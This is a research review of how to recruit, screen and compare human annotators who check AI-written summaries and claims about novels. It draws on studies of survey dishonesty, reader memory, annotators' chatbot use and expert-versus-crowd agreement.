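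However, the answers are less reliable when few people have read the book. If one person in 50 wrongly ticks the box for a novel that one in 300 has read, about six out of seven of those who tick it haven't read it. Anyone who ticks the box would still need a test before starting work. Asking people to name the recent novels they have read, without showing them a list, should reduce false claims.

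Freelance sites take longer to search but suit the work better once the researcher has found someone. Checking one book for FABLES took about 11 hours, and annotators for NoCha exchanged many messages with the researchers about their claims. On Upwork, which both projects used, the two sides can discuss the job, agree on a price and work together again on another book.

Firms that supply experts take over the search and usually some of the training and supervision. They are most useful when a project needs a rare qualification, such as experience as a book editor. The client pays the firm on top of the annotators' wages and may have little direct contact with the annotators. For a new novel, the firm faces the same shortage of readers as everyone else.

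### Famous books, new books and the second reader

That shortage is hard to avoid because widely read books are unsuitable for testing models. Plenty of people could check claims about *The Great Gatsby*, but it is badly contaminated. Few people have read a novel that came out last month, though it has hardly been contaminated yet. Karpinska and colleagues included *Gatsby* and three other classics in NoCha mainly because they could publish the data for books that are out of copyright. The other 63 books are recent.

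A project can use just one annotator per book by choosing a book that person has already read. To measure agreement between annotators, it needs a second person who has read the same book.

| Project | Books | How the annotators came to know them | Books with a second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLES | 26 | Had read them for pleasure | 2 |
| NoCha | 67 | Nearly all had read them by choice | 6 |
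| OpenAI's 2021 study | 40 | OpenAI paid them to read | 40 |
| NovelQA | 89 | Had read them for courses or out of interest | At least 5 |

Only the project that paid people to read the books had two readers for every book. For FABLES, Kim and colleagues had to hire new people as second readers for two books, and those readers labeled only 115 of the 3,158 claims.

For NoCha, Karpinska and colleagues found five of their six second readers among the people already working on other books. Such overlap is more likely than it seems, because a group of 23 people contains 253 possible pairs, and any two who have read the same book can give a second opinion on it. Finding a second reader for one particular novel is much harder, because only the other 22 people could have read it. A project can therefore ask all its annotators for a full list of their recent reading before it buys any books, and favour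 titles that appear on two lists. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they chose which novels to check a second time.

Books that two people have read tend to be bestsellers, though, and bestsellers attract reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions within days of publication. Choosing a bestseller makes it easier to find a second reader but shortens the time before a new model has trained on writing about the book. The 40 books that Wu and colleagues used were a fair test for GPT-3, whose training data did not include them, but they would not be a fair test for a current model. Testing a newer model on unfamiliar books means buying new books and finding people who have read them, although some of the old annotators may have kept up with new releases.

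For the sixth book in NoCha, a volunteer read the novel for the task and labelled the claims straight after finishing it. At the wage in FABLES, paying someone for 12 hours of reading would cost about $220, plus the usual fee for checking. That may be worth it for a few books, even when prior readers check the rest. It is often necessary for an unpublished manuscript, because the author may be the only person who already knows the story.

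## Testing whether an annotator has read and remembers the book

FABLES (Kim and colleagues) and NoCha (Karpinska and colleagues) relied on annotators' own statements that they had read the book. An annotator may be lying, or may have read the book but forgotten much of it or confused it with a film or a sequel. A test strict enough to catch every liar would also turn away many honest readers with ordinary memories, so a project has to decide whether it is testing for false claims or faulty memory.

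### Claiming to have read a book

Nobody seems to have measured how often paid annotators lie about having read a novel. The closest evidence comes from online surveys restricted to certain people. In *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017) first asked about 1,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers what they owned, when no answer could earn them anything extra, and 7% said they had a kayak. Two months later, they offered the same group a paid survey for kayak owners. Of the 146 people who completed it, 83% had changed their earlier answer to get in. In a comparison group that answered when nothing depended on the question, only 4% changed their answer, so new purchases and careless clicking explain very little of the 83%.

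People lied less about their age, sex and religious upbringing than about owning pets or kayaks. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues attribute this partly to claims about possessions being harder to disprove. A claim to have read a novel is at least as hard to disprove. Recent novels also have few readers, and Chandler and Paolacci (*Lie for a Dime*, 2017) warn that impostors can make up a large share of respondents when a study looks for a rare group.

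Other experiments have found less lying. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, describes one in which 10.5% to 22.8% of participants falsely claimed to meet a survey's flu vaccine requirement when their payment depended on it. The freelancers in FABLES and NoCha probably also lied less than the kayak owners, because they chose which books to name and knew they would have to spend hours explaining their answers. Someone who hadn't read *Yellowface* could name a novel they had read instead.

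Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking the qualifying question in a separate survey, before anyone knows which answer leads to paid work. Asking for proof also works, but it may exclude qualified people. When one of the researchers advertised a study for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews, almost 900 people started it, and all but 33 dropped out when they had to provide a screenshot, some perhaps because they didn't want to reveal their accounts. For a novel, the equivalent would be a dated Goodreads entry or a page from an e-reader's library, but someone can own a book or mark it as read without finishing it.

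### Titles and authors that don't exist

Another way to catch false claims is to ask about invented books or authors. Psychologists developed this method to measure how much people read, because people are tempted to exaggerate on questionnaires. *Dutch Author Recognition Test* describes the original Author Recognition Test, in which Stanovich and West mixed the names of 50 popular fiction writers with 50 names of unknown people. They asked participants to mark the authors they knew and told them they would lose points for choosing a false name. Among 61 people, the scores correlated with spelling ability at 0.46, while scores on a similar test with magazine titles showed no significant correlation.

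A later version has 65 real authors and 65 invented ones. *Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature* gives the scoring rule:

score = real authors chosen − invented authors chosen

Suppose that three people take the test:

| | Real authors chosen | Invented authors chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Dev | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Someone who chooses every name | 65 | 65 | 0 |

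Choosing every name earns nothing, as it should. But Cara and Dev get the same score, so an employer who saw only the totals wouldn't know that Dev had claimed to know 26 people who don't exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* calculates one figure for how well a person tells real items from invented ones and another for how readily they claim to know things. One item in five is invented. The second figure remained valid even when the researchers warned participants about the invented items or asked them to fake a good impression.

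The scoring rule matters when the list has more real items than invented ones. *No evidence that same‐language subtitles improve children's reading fluency* used 30 real book titles and 15 invented ones, and gave a point for each real title a child ticked and each invented one left blank. A child who ticked everything would have scored 30 out of 45, or 67%. *Word Reading Fluency*, which used a list of children's authors, subtracted the proportion of invented names chosen from the proportion of real ones, a rule that would give such a child zero.

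People who claim to know invented things may sincerely believe they do. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, reports that self-described experts were more likely to confidently claim to know made-up terms such as "meta-toxins", even after a warning. Taking an easy geography quiz also made people rate their knowledge of geography more highly. A keen reader may likewise believe that they have read a novel that doesn't exist, particularly if its title sounds like those of several real novels.

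To use the method for hiring, a project could list the titles of ten recent novels and ten invented ones, and ask applicants which they have finished. An untruthful applicant with a 20% chance of ticking each invented title would have an 89% chance of ticking at least one. An honest applicant with a 1% chance of ticking each by mistake would have a 10% chance of ticking at least one. Rejecting only people who tick two or more would reduce wrongful rejections to 0.4% of honest applicants, but would catch only 62% of untruthful ones.

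*Testing the validity of a self-report scale, author recognition test* reports that the authors people recognise vary between countries and change within short periods, so the list would need regular updates. Applicants could also look up the titles. A computerised test in *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning* allowed ten seconds per name, which leaves little time for a search.

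No book annotation project appears to have used a test of this kind. Adding one to a recruitment survey would cost little, but the test only shows whether someone's claims are generally believable. A person who avoids every invented title may still not have read *Yellowface*. A project could test for one book by mixing its characters' names with invented ones, but names are among the first things readers forget.

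### What readers remember

Stanhope, Cohen and Conway (1993), in *Very long‐term retention of a novel*, tested 140 former students who had studied Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* at university between 3 and 39 months earlier. The students described their most vivid memory of the novel, recalled its characters and took a fact verification test about the story. They forgot characters' names faster than their roles. For example, someone might remember the father who believes only in facts but forget that he is called Gradgrind. Memory for both names and roles fell rapidly in the first few months and then levelled off, with some knowledge remaining after 39 months.

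The fact verification test is the closest to an annotator's job. The students did better on important events than on minor ones. Their confidence fell over time, but they could generally tell which of their answers were accurate. An annotation project can therefore ask readers how sure they are and have them look up the claims they doubt. The students' marks for an essay on the novel also predicted how well they remembered it. They had studied the book for a course, so people who read a thriller on holiday may remember less.

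*Event Cognition and Holistic versus Fragmented Remembering and Forgetting* (Parra, Antes and Radvansky, 2024) used a harder test. In it, 85 college students answered questions about *1984*, *Lord of the Flies*, *The Scarlet Letter* or *To Kill a Mockingbird*, between about two months and 13 years after reading the book. Each question gave part of an event, and students chose which of six options belonged with it. For example, the right answer for the apartment in *1984* was the diary, and the wrong answers included a glass paperweight that appears elsewhere in the book.

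The students got 35% of the questions right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to only about 22% of the questions. Students who had read the book long ago did no worse than those who had read it more recently, which fits Stanhope and colleagues' finding that most forgetting happens early. The students scored 42% on events with four or more causal links to the rest of the plot and 34% on the others.

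These results suggest that an annotator who relies on memory alone will be much better at judging the main plot than the details. They don't mean that annotators get two-thirds of their labels wrong, because the students had no copy of the book to consult, and many of the questions concerned objects and places that a summary would leave out.

One pair of claims in NoCha, for example, was about whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three. The second reader chose three, but the couple had been together for three years and engaged for only two, which the novel mentions once.

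*A novel study* (Doolen and Radvansky, 2021) tested people's memory of four novels over several years and found that they remembered earlier events better than later ones. Kim and colleagues found the opposite bias in AI summaries, with even the two strongest models in their study giving too much space to the end of the book. An annotator may therefore have to check the most claims about the chapters they remember least. Choosing enthusiastic readers wouldn't necessarily help, because Doolen and Radvansky found no relationship between how interesting people had found a novel and how well they remembered it.

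Forgetting also makes some false claims harder to notice. Parra and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fisher and Radvansky, who tested people on stories immediately and up to 12 weeks later. People forgot the exact wording first, and their memory for the ideas stated in the text dropped sharply after a week. Their understanding of what had happened declined little over the 12 weeks. However, this understanding includes what readers infer from general knowledge as well as what the text states. A reader who remembers that June envied Athena may accept the false claim that June also admired her, because admiration and envy often go together.

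An event that a reader has forgotten entirely may be less of a risk, because the reader knows to search the text for it. Another paper called *A novel study* (Parra and Radvansky, 2024) found that readers tended to remember or forget the parts of an event together, more than chance would predict.

### Films and sequels

NoCha's second readers disagreed with the original labels on only one other pair, which was about *The Great Gatsby*. The annotator who wrote the pair had confused parts of the novel with parts of a film. Karpinska and colleagues then rechecked all the claims about the four classics. They considered the problem specific to *Gatsby* among the books they had double-checked, because the recent novels had no film versions when they collected the data.

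That protection disappears when a studio adapts one of the books. An annotator who read the novel in 2023 and watched a series based on it in 2026 has two versions of the plot in mind, and the later one may be clearer. Parra and colleagues dealt with this by asking students whether they had read the entire novel and whether they had seen a film or stage production of it. They tested each student only on novels the student knew from the book alone. Any recruitment survey could include the same two questions.

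Sequels cause a similar problem. NoCha includes both *Divine Rivals* and its sequel, *Ruthless Vows*, and someone who has read both may judge a claim about the first book by what happens in the second. NoCha's guidelines therefore required that someone who had read only one volume of a series be able to evaluate every claim about that volume. But a reader of the whole series can still misremember which volume a scene comes from, so it helps to hire people who have just finished the relevant volume and haven't started the next one.

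### Quizzes and paid trials

A short quiz is the obvious way to check whether someone knows a book, but a good one is hard to write. Anyone who has spent five minutes reading a review of *Yellowface* can say who wrote the manuscript that June publishes, so a high score on questions like that doesn't show that an applicant has read the novel. Quizzes on classics are even easier to pass without reading the book, because an applicant can ask a chatbot, which can answer questions about the plot without being given the text.

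Making the questions more obscure causes the quiz to reject more people who have read the book. Suppose a quiz has ten questions as hard as those that Parra and colleagues used, each with six options, and applicants need five correct answers to pass. Someone who guesses every answer has less than a 2% chance of passing, but a reader with a 35% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about a quarter of the time.

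The best questions are about events that matter to the plot but reviewers tend to leave out, such as how one character learns another's secret. Questions about events that never happen, such as Patricia confronting June, also help because a plot summary rarely rules them out. To check the quiz, researchers can give it to a few people who have read only the publisher's description and some reviews, then drop the questions these people get right.

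A paid trial is closer to the real work. At the pace and wage in FABLES, labelling 20 claims takes about 1.8 hours and costs $33. About half of the claims should be false, so that an applicant can't do well by marking everything as faithful. But someone has to know the correct answers already, and a project hiring its first reader for a book has nobody who does.

NoCha's training task partly avoids this, because annotators have to write the true counterpart to a model's false claim. In one false claim from the guidelines, Martha marries Jonathan Strong, an art broker, "despite her romantic ties with Patrick". In the book, she marries Jonathan before she becomes involved with Patrick. To correct the claim, the annotator has to keep the marriage and change the order of events. An applicant who hasn't read the novel can't tell which detail is wrong and might change Jonathan's profession instead,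 which would produce a second false claim.

Researchers who haven't read the book can check the corrected version by looking up the scenes the annotator describes. Karpinska and colleagues used the task to train people they had already recruited, and they kept the pairs that passed their quality checks. The task would work equally well as a test before hiring.

Both projects also made annotators justify their answers, which continues to test them after hiring. A simple program can check whether each quotation appears word for word in the e-book, but an annotator who hasn't read the book can still find a sentence containing the right names by searching for them.

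A written explanation is harder to fake by searching the text. One of the NoCha researchers explained who fathered Emily Sparrow's child in *How to Solve Your Own Murder* by tracing the family from Emily's baby, Laura, to Laura's daughter, Annie, who learns from John that he is her grandfather. A search for "Emily" and "pregnant" would probably miss that conversation.

### Annotators who use AI

An explanation like that used to be good evidence that a person had read the book. Now an annotator can upload the novel to a chatbot and ask it to label the claims and write the explanations. The labels might be mostly correct, but they would not be human verdicts, and a model tested on them would be scored partly on its agreement with another model.

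Earlier estimates of how often online workers use AI range from 0% to 35%, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Those estimates relied on workers' own statements or unreliable detection tools, so the study linked ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions on Prolific. AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, and researchers routinely approved them. This is the most direct evidence so far, but people who donate their chat histories may have less to hide, and the histories don't show the use of other chatbots.

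A survey of researchers seems to give a gloomier picture. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, questioned 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI use in their data. The two results are compatible, because a researcher needs to see only one suspicious answer among thousands to be counted. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer the survey itself.)

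Both studies deal mostly with short tasks. Annotating a novel takes much longer, which gives people more reason to cheat. Book annotators also write explanations, which resemble answers to open-ended questions. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used AI for such questions. Cheating can also do more damage in a small team. In FABLES, one annotator who relied on a chatbot could have spoiled the labels for two whole books.

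The 44 researchers who had noticed AI use mostly cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of them. Only five had used automatic detection tools. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of data. Writing style can't reveal AI use in a true-or-false label, and speed is a poor guide for book annotation because working times in FABLES varied so widely.

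Technical barriers to AI use have mixed results. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a survey that blocked copying and pasting for 51 participants. At least 27.5% of them may still have used AI. For 13.7%, the record of keystrokes was missing, which suggests that they had altered or disabled the survey's code. The survey also received useless answers from 29.4% of participants, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Blocking copy and paste would also hinder honest book annotators, who need to copy quotations from the text.

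A better test for book annotation is to include some claims that current chatbots get wrong, as GPT-4o did with the claim about Wyatt's apology in *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*. An annotator who makes one such mistake may have misread the scene, but one who repeats a particular chatbot's errors on several claims has probably been using it. The researchers would need to be certain of the correct answers and choose new claims whenever the chatbots improve.

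Researchers can also talk to the annotator. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest supervised online sessions when a study depends on authentic human answers, and one of the researchers they surveyed preferred a small in-house group with random checks. For a novel, the session could be a ten-minute video call in which the applicant explains why a character did something and answers follow-up questions. At the FABLES wage, the applicant's time would cost about $3.

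## Comparing experts, readers and crowd workers

An applicant who can explain a character's motives on a video call has shown that they know the book. Many projects want more than this and ask for experts, but "expert" can mean several things. A checker may know the book well. They may have training in literature or writing, which should help them recognise irony or an unreliable narrator (one whose account the reader isn't meant to trust). Or they may know the book's subject, as a naval historian would when checking claims about *The Wager*. A checker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and some claims require only one. To check whether Patricia confronts June in *Yellowface*, for example, someone needs to have read the novel but doesn't need training in literature.

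Most direct comparisons of different kinds of checkers use texts much shorter than a book, because researchers can afford to have several groups read the same short text. The comparisons also tend to change more than one thing at a time, such as who the checkers are and how much of the text they saw.

### Readers and skimmers

One experiment with crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online, usually without special training) comes close to isolating the effect of reading the text. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens, a twentieth of a book-length text. They recruited 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two tasks. In one, workers read the whole text and answered its questions with no time limit. In the other, they saw a question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the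 text, and then five more seconds to choose one of four answers.

Workers who read everything chose the official answer 91.2% of the time, compared with 48.2% for those given 45 seconds and 25% for random guessing. Both groups came from the same pool, so differences in education or talent are unlikely to explain the gap. The workers with 45 seconds improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, but remained well below those who read everything.

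The official answers were majority votes that included the readers' own votes, which inflates the 91.2% figure. Pang and colleagues therefore had three new workers read each of 20 texts. The new workers' majority answer matched the official answer on 93.5% of all questions and on 89.1% of the questions that most skimmers had got wrong.

These workers were a highly selected group. They needed at least 1,000 accepted tasks on the site and had to pass a ten-question test on a passage of about 3,000 words. Two of the questions were deliberately ambiguous. Of the 148 people who took the test, 103 failed. The researchers later dropped 11 workers for low accuracy.

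The 22 freelancers who wrote the questions weren't asked for a literary background, but 15 had degrees in English, literature, philosophy, creative writing or education, and 11 had taught English or literature. Their answers differed from the official ones on about 4% of questions, compared with about 9% for the crowd workers who read the text. The freelancers were answering questions they had written themselves, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of their training.

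### A human score from 15 minutes' work

Researchers often compare a model's score with a human score, which can be misleading if the people had no time to read. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents, including novels. Human experts answered 53.7% correctly, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 57.7%.

The experts could search the documents and answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes. At the average reading speed that Brysbaert found for fiction, they could have read 3,900 words in that time, or about 5% of a novel of the median length in the literary questions (72,000 words). They got 47% of these questions right. On two sets of questions about groups of documents they scored 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they could decline to answer.

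The way Bai and colleagues selected questions lowered the human score further, because it left out the experts' quickest correct answers. If an expert answered a question correctly within three minutes, its writer had to make it harder. Bai and colleagues also sent back questions that three smaller models all answered correctly.

The question writers used documents they had read or worked with. When the researchers checked 70 of their answers against the evidence, 68 were completely correct. The o1-preview model did better than people searching unfamiliar documents under a time limit, but that is a much easier standard to beat than the accuracy of someone who knows the text.

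### Questions written from summaries

The 2018 dataset NarrativeQA avoided the cost of reading in another way, by having crowd workers write questions from summaries. *Discourse-Aware Semantic Self-Attention for Narrative Reading Comprehension* (2019) gives its size as 1,572 books and film scripts, with more than 46,000 questions.

Workers can't ask about anything the summary leaves out. According to Pang and colleagues, more than 60% of the questions ask "what" or "who", and fewer than 10% ask for a reason. In their own dataset, whose writers read the full texts, about a quarter of the questions begin with "why". Many of the books are also famous, so models may already know them.

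Mistakes in the summaries can also end up in the answers. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) examined the 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set and found that 8 came with a summary of a different work. The 320 questions about these books were impossible to answer from the text supplied, the same problem Wu and colleagues had noticed in 2021.

Bonomo and colleagues removed these books, along with plays and texts that don't tell a story, and had the model Claude 3.5 Haiku look for faults in the remaining 4,223 questions and their answers. It changed 1,608 of them, or 38%, but many of the changes only reworded something that was already acceptable, so this figure overstates the error rate. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 583 by hand and appear to have found 80% to 85% of the original questions acceptable. The faults included misspelled names, questions with false assumptions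 and incomplete answers.

However, the model made its corrections from the summaries. If a character dies in Rome in the novel but in Paris in the summary, the corrected answer will still be Paris. Finding such errors would require someone who has read the book.

### Crowd workers and good prose

People who haven't seen the source may also judge a summary by how well it reads. *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) compared Mechanical Turk workers with the expert judges of the 2009 Text Analysis Conference, where teams submitted programs that condensed ten news articles into 100 words. Gillick and Liu chose eight programs and 44 topics, and had two workers score each summary from 1 to 10. The experiment cost $55.

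One of the eight programs copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Experts and workers both gave it the highest marks for language, which makes sense because its sentences were in their original order. For overall quality, which also depends on content, experts ranked it sixth and workers first. Today's models write fluently even when they get the plot wrong, so a checker who is swayed by good prose will approve almost everything they write.

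The workers also disagreed a lot with each other. Differences between individual workers accounted for 44% of the variation in their overall scores, while differences between the programs accounted for only 5%. For the experts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The experts weren't especially consistent either. When the same expert scored two identical summaries, the scores matched just over half the time.

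The task may explain part of the gap between the groups. The workers never saw the news articles and instead compared each summary with two that experts had written. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the work because people had finished in under 25 seconds. The experiment is also old, and it measured general quality, which is harder to define than whether a claim is true. Still, newer projects have had similar trouble with crowd workers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, for example, reports discarding many of the answers its researchers had paid for.

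### Errors that several readers missed

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) gave every checker the full text of the stories. They collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had AI models write three summaries of each. The stories average about 770 words, or roughly three minutes of reading, and the summaries about 140. Few people had read the stories online, so the models were unlikely to have seen any discussion of them.

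The researchers first compared workers from two hiring sites, Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Four workers from each site judged whether each summary was consistent with its story, and a summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, and the Upwork freelancers passed 64%. When the researchers did the task themselves, they passed 45%.

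These percentages match the results for a group of 33 summaries by older models. If they come from that group, the Mechanical Turk workers rejected one summary, the freelancers 12 and the researchers 18. In the final labels, which the researchers assembled later from several rounds of checking, 25 of the 33 are rejected.

In STORYSUMM, Subbiah and colleagues advise against using Mechanical Turk to check faithfulness, citing research showing that the quality of answers on the site has fallen sharply. But QuALITY's workers on the same site did well after passing a reading test that most applicants failed. STORYSUMM mentions a test only for the freelancers hired next. Its result is a good reason to avoid unscreened crowd workers, but it doesn't show that carefully selected ones would do badly.

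Three freelancers then checked all 96 summaries sentence by sentence and explained every objection. If at least two objected to the same sentence, the summary counted as unfaithful. The three agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two people) of 0.85. Most projects would have accepted these labels without further checks.

Three of the researchers judged the same summaries without seeing the freelancers' labels. They assessed each summary as a whole and discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a verdict. This took about ten hours in total. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries. They ended up rejecting 19 summaries that the freelancers had accepted and accepting 11 that the freelancers had rejected.

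A third group, also freelancers, worked with a list of possible errors from GPT-4. After reviewing this group's objections and combining the results, the researchers labeled 60 of the 96 summaries unfaithful. The table compares each group's judgments with those final labels.

| Checkers | Method | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Caught by this group alone | Faithful summaries rejected (of 36) |
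|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers | Sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Three researchers | Whole summary, with discussion | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| Three other freelancers | Whole summary, with suggestions from GPT-4 | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The freelancers who agreed so well had missed 25 of the 60. In one story, a man sets out dinner on Valentine's Day, his guest remarks that there is only one plate, and he kills her and eats her heart. A summary said that he prepared the meal for her, and only the researchers noticed the mistake. In another story, a woman approaches a man who says he has a husband, and the husband then calls her a Karen. The summary attributed the insult to the first man, and only the freelancers who had GPT-4's suggestions caught the mistake.

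Both errors are obvious once someone points them out. The readers understood the stories well enough, but they overlooked the incorrect details because the summaries were otherwise close to the truth. The freelancers mostly missed the same things, so their high agreement did not reveal the problem. According to Subbiah and colleagues, the errors everyone caught tended to be about the main events, while the harder ones were often small details or slight changes of meaning.

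The table is a poor basis for ranking experts against lay readers. The three researchers had experience checking summaries, which is different from knowing literature or the subject of a story. They also discussed their verdicts, while the freelancers worked sentence by sentence. The researchers accepted every error that either group had found, so the final labels favour both groups and neither has any wrongful rejections. The best-supported conclusion is that each group and method finds errors that the others miss.

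Weak labels can also make an automatic checker look better than it is. Subbiah and colleagues tested several checkers using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. Against the freelancers' labels, the best checker scored 67.1% and the researchers scored 68.7%, so the checker seemed nearly as good as the researchers. Against the final labels, the checker scored 65.3% and the researchers scored 85.8%, although some of the researchers' lead comes from having helped make those labels.

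An average novel in FABLES is over 100 times as long as one of these stories, and nearly every book had only one reader checking its summaries. Splitting the summaries into atomic claims should have helped the readers, but some of the claims they marked as faithful probably contain the same kind of errors.

### Writers checking summaries of their own stories

Writers should know their own stories better than anyone else does. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers, eight of them with writing degrees and seven with published work. The writers supplied 25 short stories that they had never put online, averaging about 4,300 tokens and none longer than 9,900. Three models summarised the stories, though Claude 2.1 refused two because of their content.

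The writers received $50 per story for sharing it and rating the summaries. Seven of the nine also marked individual errors in the summaries of 23 stories, for another $50 per story, or $1,150 in total. The researchers took 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries, while the writers took only 5 to 10 minutes to review the summaries.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
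| Summaries rated entirely correct | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Errors about the story | 16 | 26 | 62 |
| Interpretations that the story doesn't support | 18 | 16 | 70 |

The two lower rows count the errors the writers marked. Of the 104 errors about the story, 39 were about what a character did, 23 were about feelings or reactions, and the rest were about who characters were, why things happened, or the time and place. Llama 2 did worst partly because it could process only a few pages at once, so it had to summarise longer stories in pieces, and it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

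Many of the errors involve something the story only implies. One narrator, on a mountain, says "The cold settled into me". The writer meant that the narrator died there, but the summary said the narrator decided to stay. Claude 2.1 was wrong about whom another narrator was attracted to, despite hints such as "I felt warm in the cheeks" about a man called Arkady. A third summary called a character's relationship with their mother difficult, but the two were close, and the difficulty was that the mother had nearly died of cancer.

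The models also had trouble with unreliable narrators, and all three received lower average scores on the ten stories that had them than on the other 15. One such narrator says he wants a small, normal life, then meets a woman who is "just like me" and loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that they shared a desire for a simple life, but nothing in the story shows that she wants one, and the reader has reason to doubt that he does.

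An attentive reader might have caught most of these errors too. Subbiah and colleagues didn't have other readers label the same summaries, so we don't know how many of the errors only the writers would have noticed. The study shows that writers are fast and can explain subtle errors, but not whether they are more accurate than a careful reader.

The writers were not entirely consistent, either. They rated each summary before marking its errors, and the top rating for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct. Yet they then marked an average of 0.89 errors about the story in summaries they had given that rating. Even people who know a text thoroughly can miss mistakes when rating a summary as a whole.

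### What an author meant

Authors know what they intended as well as what they wrote, which complicates their judgments of faithfulness. Many literary critics hold that a work means what its words support, whatever the author had in mind. Faithfulness likewise depends on whether the book supports a claim. An author who says that a character secretly hated her brother may be remembering a scene from an earlier draft or a plan for the sequel.

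The author's comments are still useful, because an author knows where to look and can point a checker to a line that others would miss. The checker can use the author's stated intention to find that line, but only the line itself counts as evidence.

In the examples above, the hints about Arkady are in the text, so anyone can check them. The death on the mountain depends more on how a reader interprets a few words. Researchers could show the ending to two people who don't know the writer's view and ask them what happens to the narrator. If both say the narrator dies, the summary is wrong. If they disagree, "can't verify" is the fairer label, even though the writer is certain.

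A third case is harder to settle. One writer objected that a summary had described the ending as contented when it "is supposed to be contemplation". The words "supposed to be" suggest that the writer was describing the plan for the story, and readers might reasonably find the ending contented.

The writers didn't treat their intentions as the only valid reading of their stories. One praised a summary for an analysis that the writer had never thought of, which would have been an error if a story could mean only what its author intended. Subbiah and colleagues did make intention the standard for one of their ratings, which asked whether a summary conveyed some of the themes, feelings or interpretation that the writer had hoped to communicate. That is a sensible question to ask a writer, but it differs from asking whether the summary is faithful to the story.

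### Training in literature

The effect of literary training is hard to isolate. The writers in *Reading Subtext* had such training, but each judged only their own stories, so their training can't be separated from their knowledge of the text. All of *LongNovel*'s annotators are literature specialists, so there is no untrained group to compare them with.

Ordinary readers seem to handle questions about plot well. NovelQA's annotators were students of English, while NoCha's were chosen because they knew the books. In both, second readers agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. This suggests that people can reliably label clear statements about a novel without studying literature.

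Training probably matters more when a claim is about theme, symbolism or tone, but it may help people explain their readings without making them agree. Crowd workers in QuALITY had trouble agreeing when a task called for judgement. Their answers to the questions had a median alpha of 0.71, but their estimates of how much of the text someone would need to answer each question had an alpha of only 0.12.

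### Knowing the subject

Researchers have tested the effect of subject knowledge even less. The 24 experts whom Bai and colleagues chose by field and year of study answered only half of the questions about single academic documents correctly. This is weak evidence against the value of subject knowledge, because the experts had so little time and the researchers had asked for questions that needed minimal expertise.

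Subject knowledge hardly matters for checking summaries of most novels, though there are exceptions. One story in *Reading Subtext* has a subplot full of ancient Greek history, and a reader who knows none may not notice when a summary gets the history wrong. Subject knowledge matters more for non-fiction, where a checker who doesn't understand a technical argument can't tell whether a summary has reversed it.

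Specialists may also find it harder to set aside what they know. Suppose a history book gives the wrong date for a shipwreck and a summary repeats it. The summary is faithful to the book, but a historian may mark the claim false because the date is wrong. The FABLES reader who corrected the order of the Icebreaker novels made a similar mistake with much less expertise. Asking specialists to quote the passage that contradicts a claim would catch many of these errors.

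People may be able to check non-fiction with less reading than fiction. In QuALITY, most skimmers got the wrong answer on 55% of the questions about fiction, 40% of those about articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 26% of those about other non-fiction. Articles often state their main points outright, so a search is more likely to find them. These pieces were short, however, and checking a long biography or a work of philosophy may be more like checking a novel.

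### Matching the checker to the claim

A project can use different kinds of people to check different claims. The table shows one possible way to divide the work, with claims taken from earlier examples where possible.

| Type of claim | Example | Suitable checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fact stated in one passage | Trey, Ace's son, welcomes Sonya to the manor | A crowd worker who has passed a reading test and has the passage |
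| Event or relationship that depends on several chapters | Patricia confronts June | Someone who has read the whole book |
| Feeling, motive or implied event | The narrator decides to stay on the mountain | Two people who have read the whole text and work separately, with the author's help if possible |
| Theme, symbolism or style | The novel grapples with the scars of colonialism | Several people who have read the book, some with literary training |
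| Technical or historical point | A ship in *The Wager* loses its way because of a navigational error | A specialist who has read the book |

The method in the top row saves money only if someone who knows the book has chosen the passage. Otherwise the passage may mislead the crowd worker, as the request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* could. The saving would also be small for claims as difficult as those in NoCha, because few of them depend on a sentence or two.

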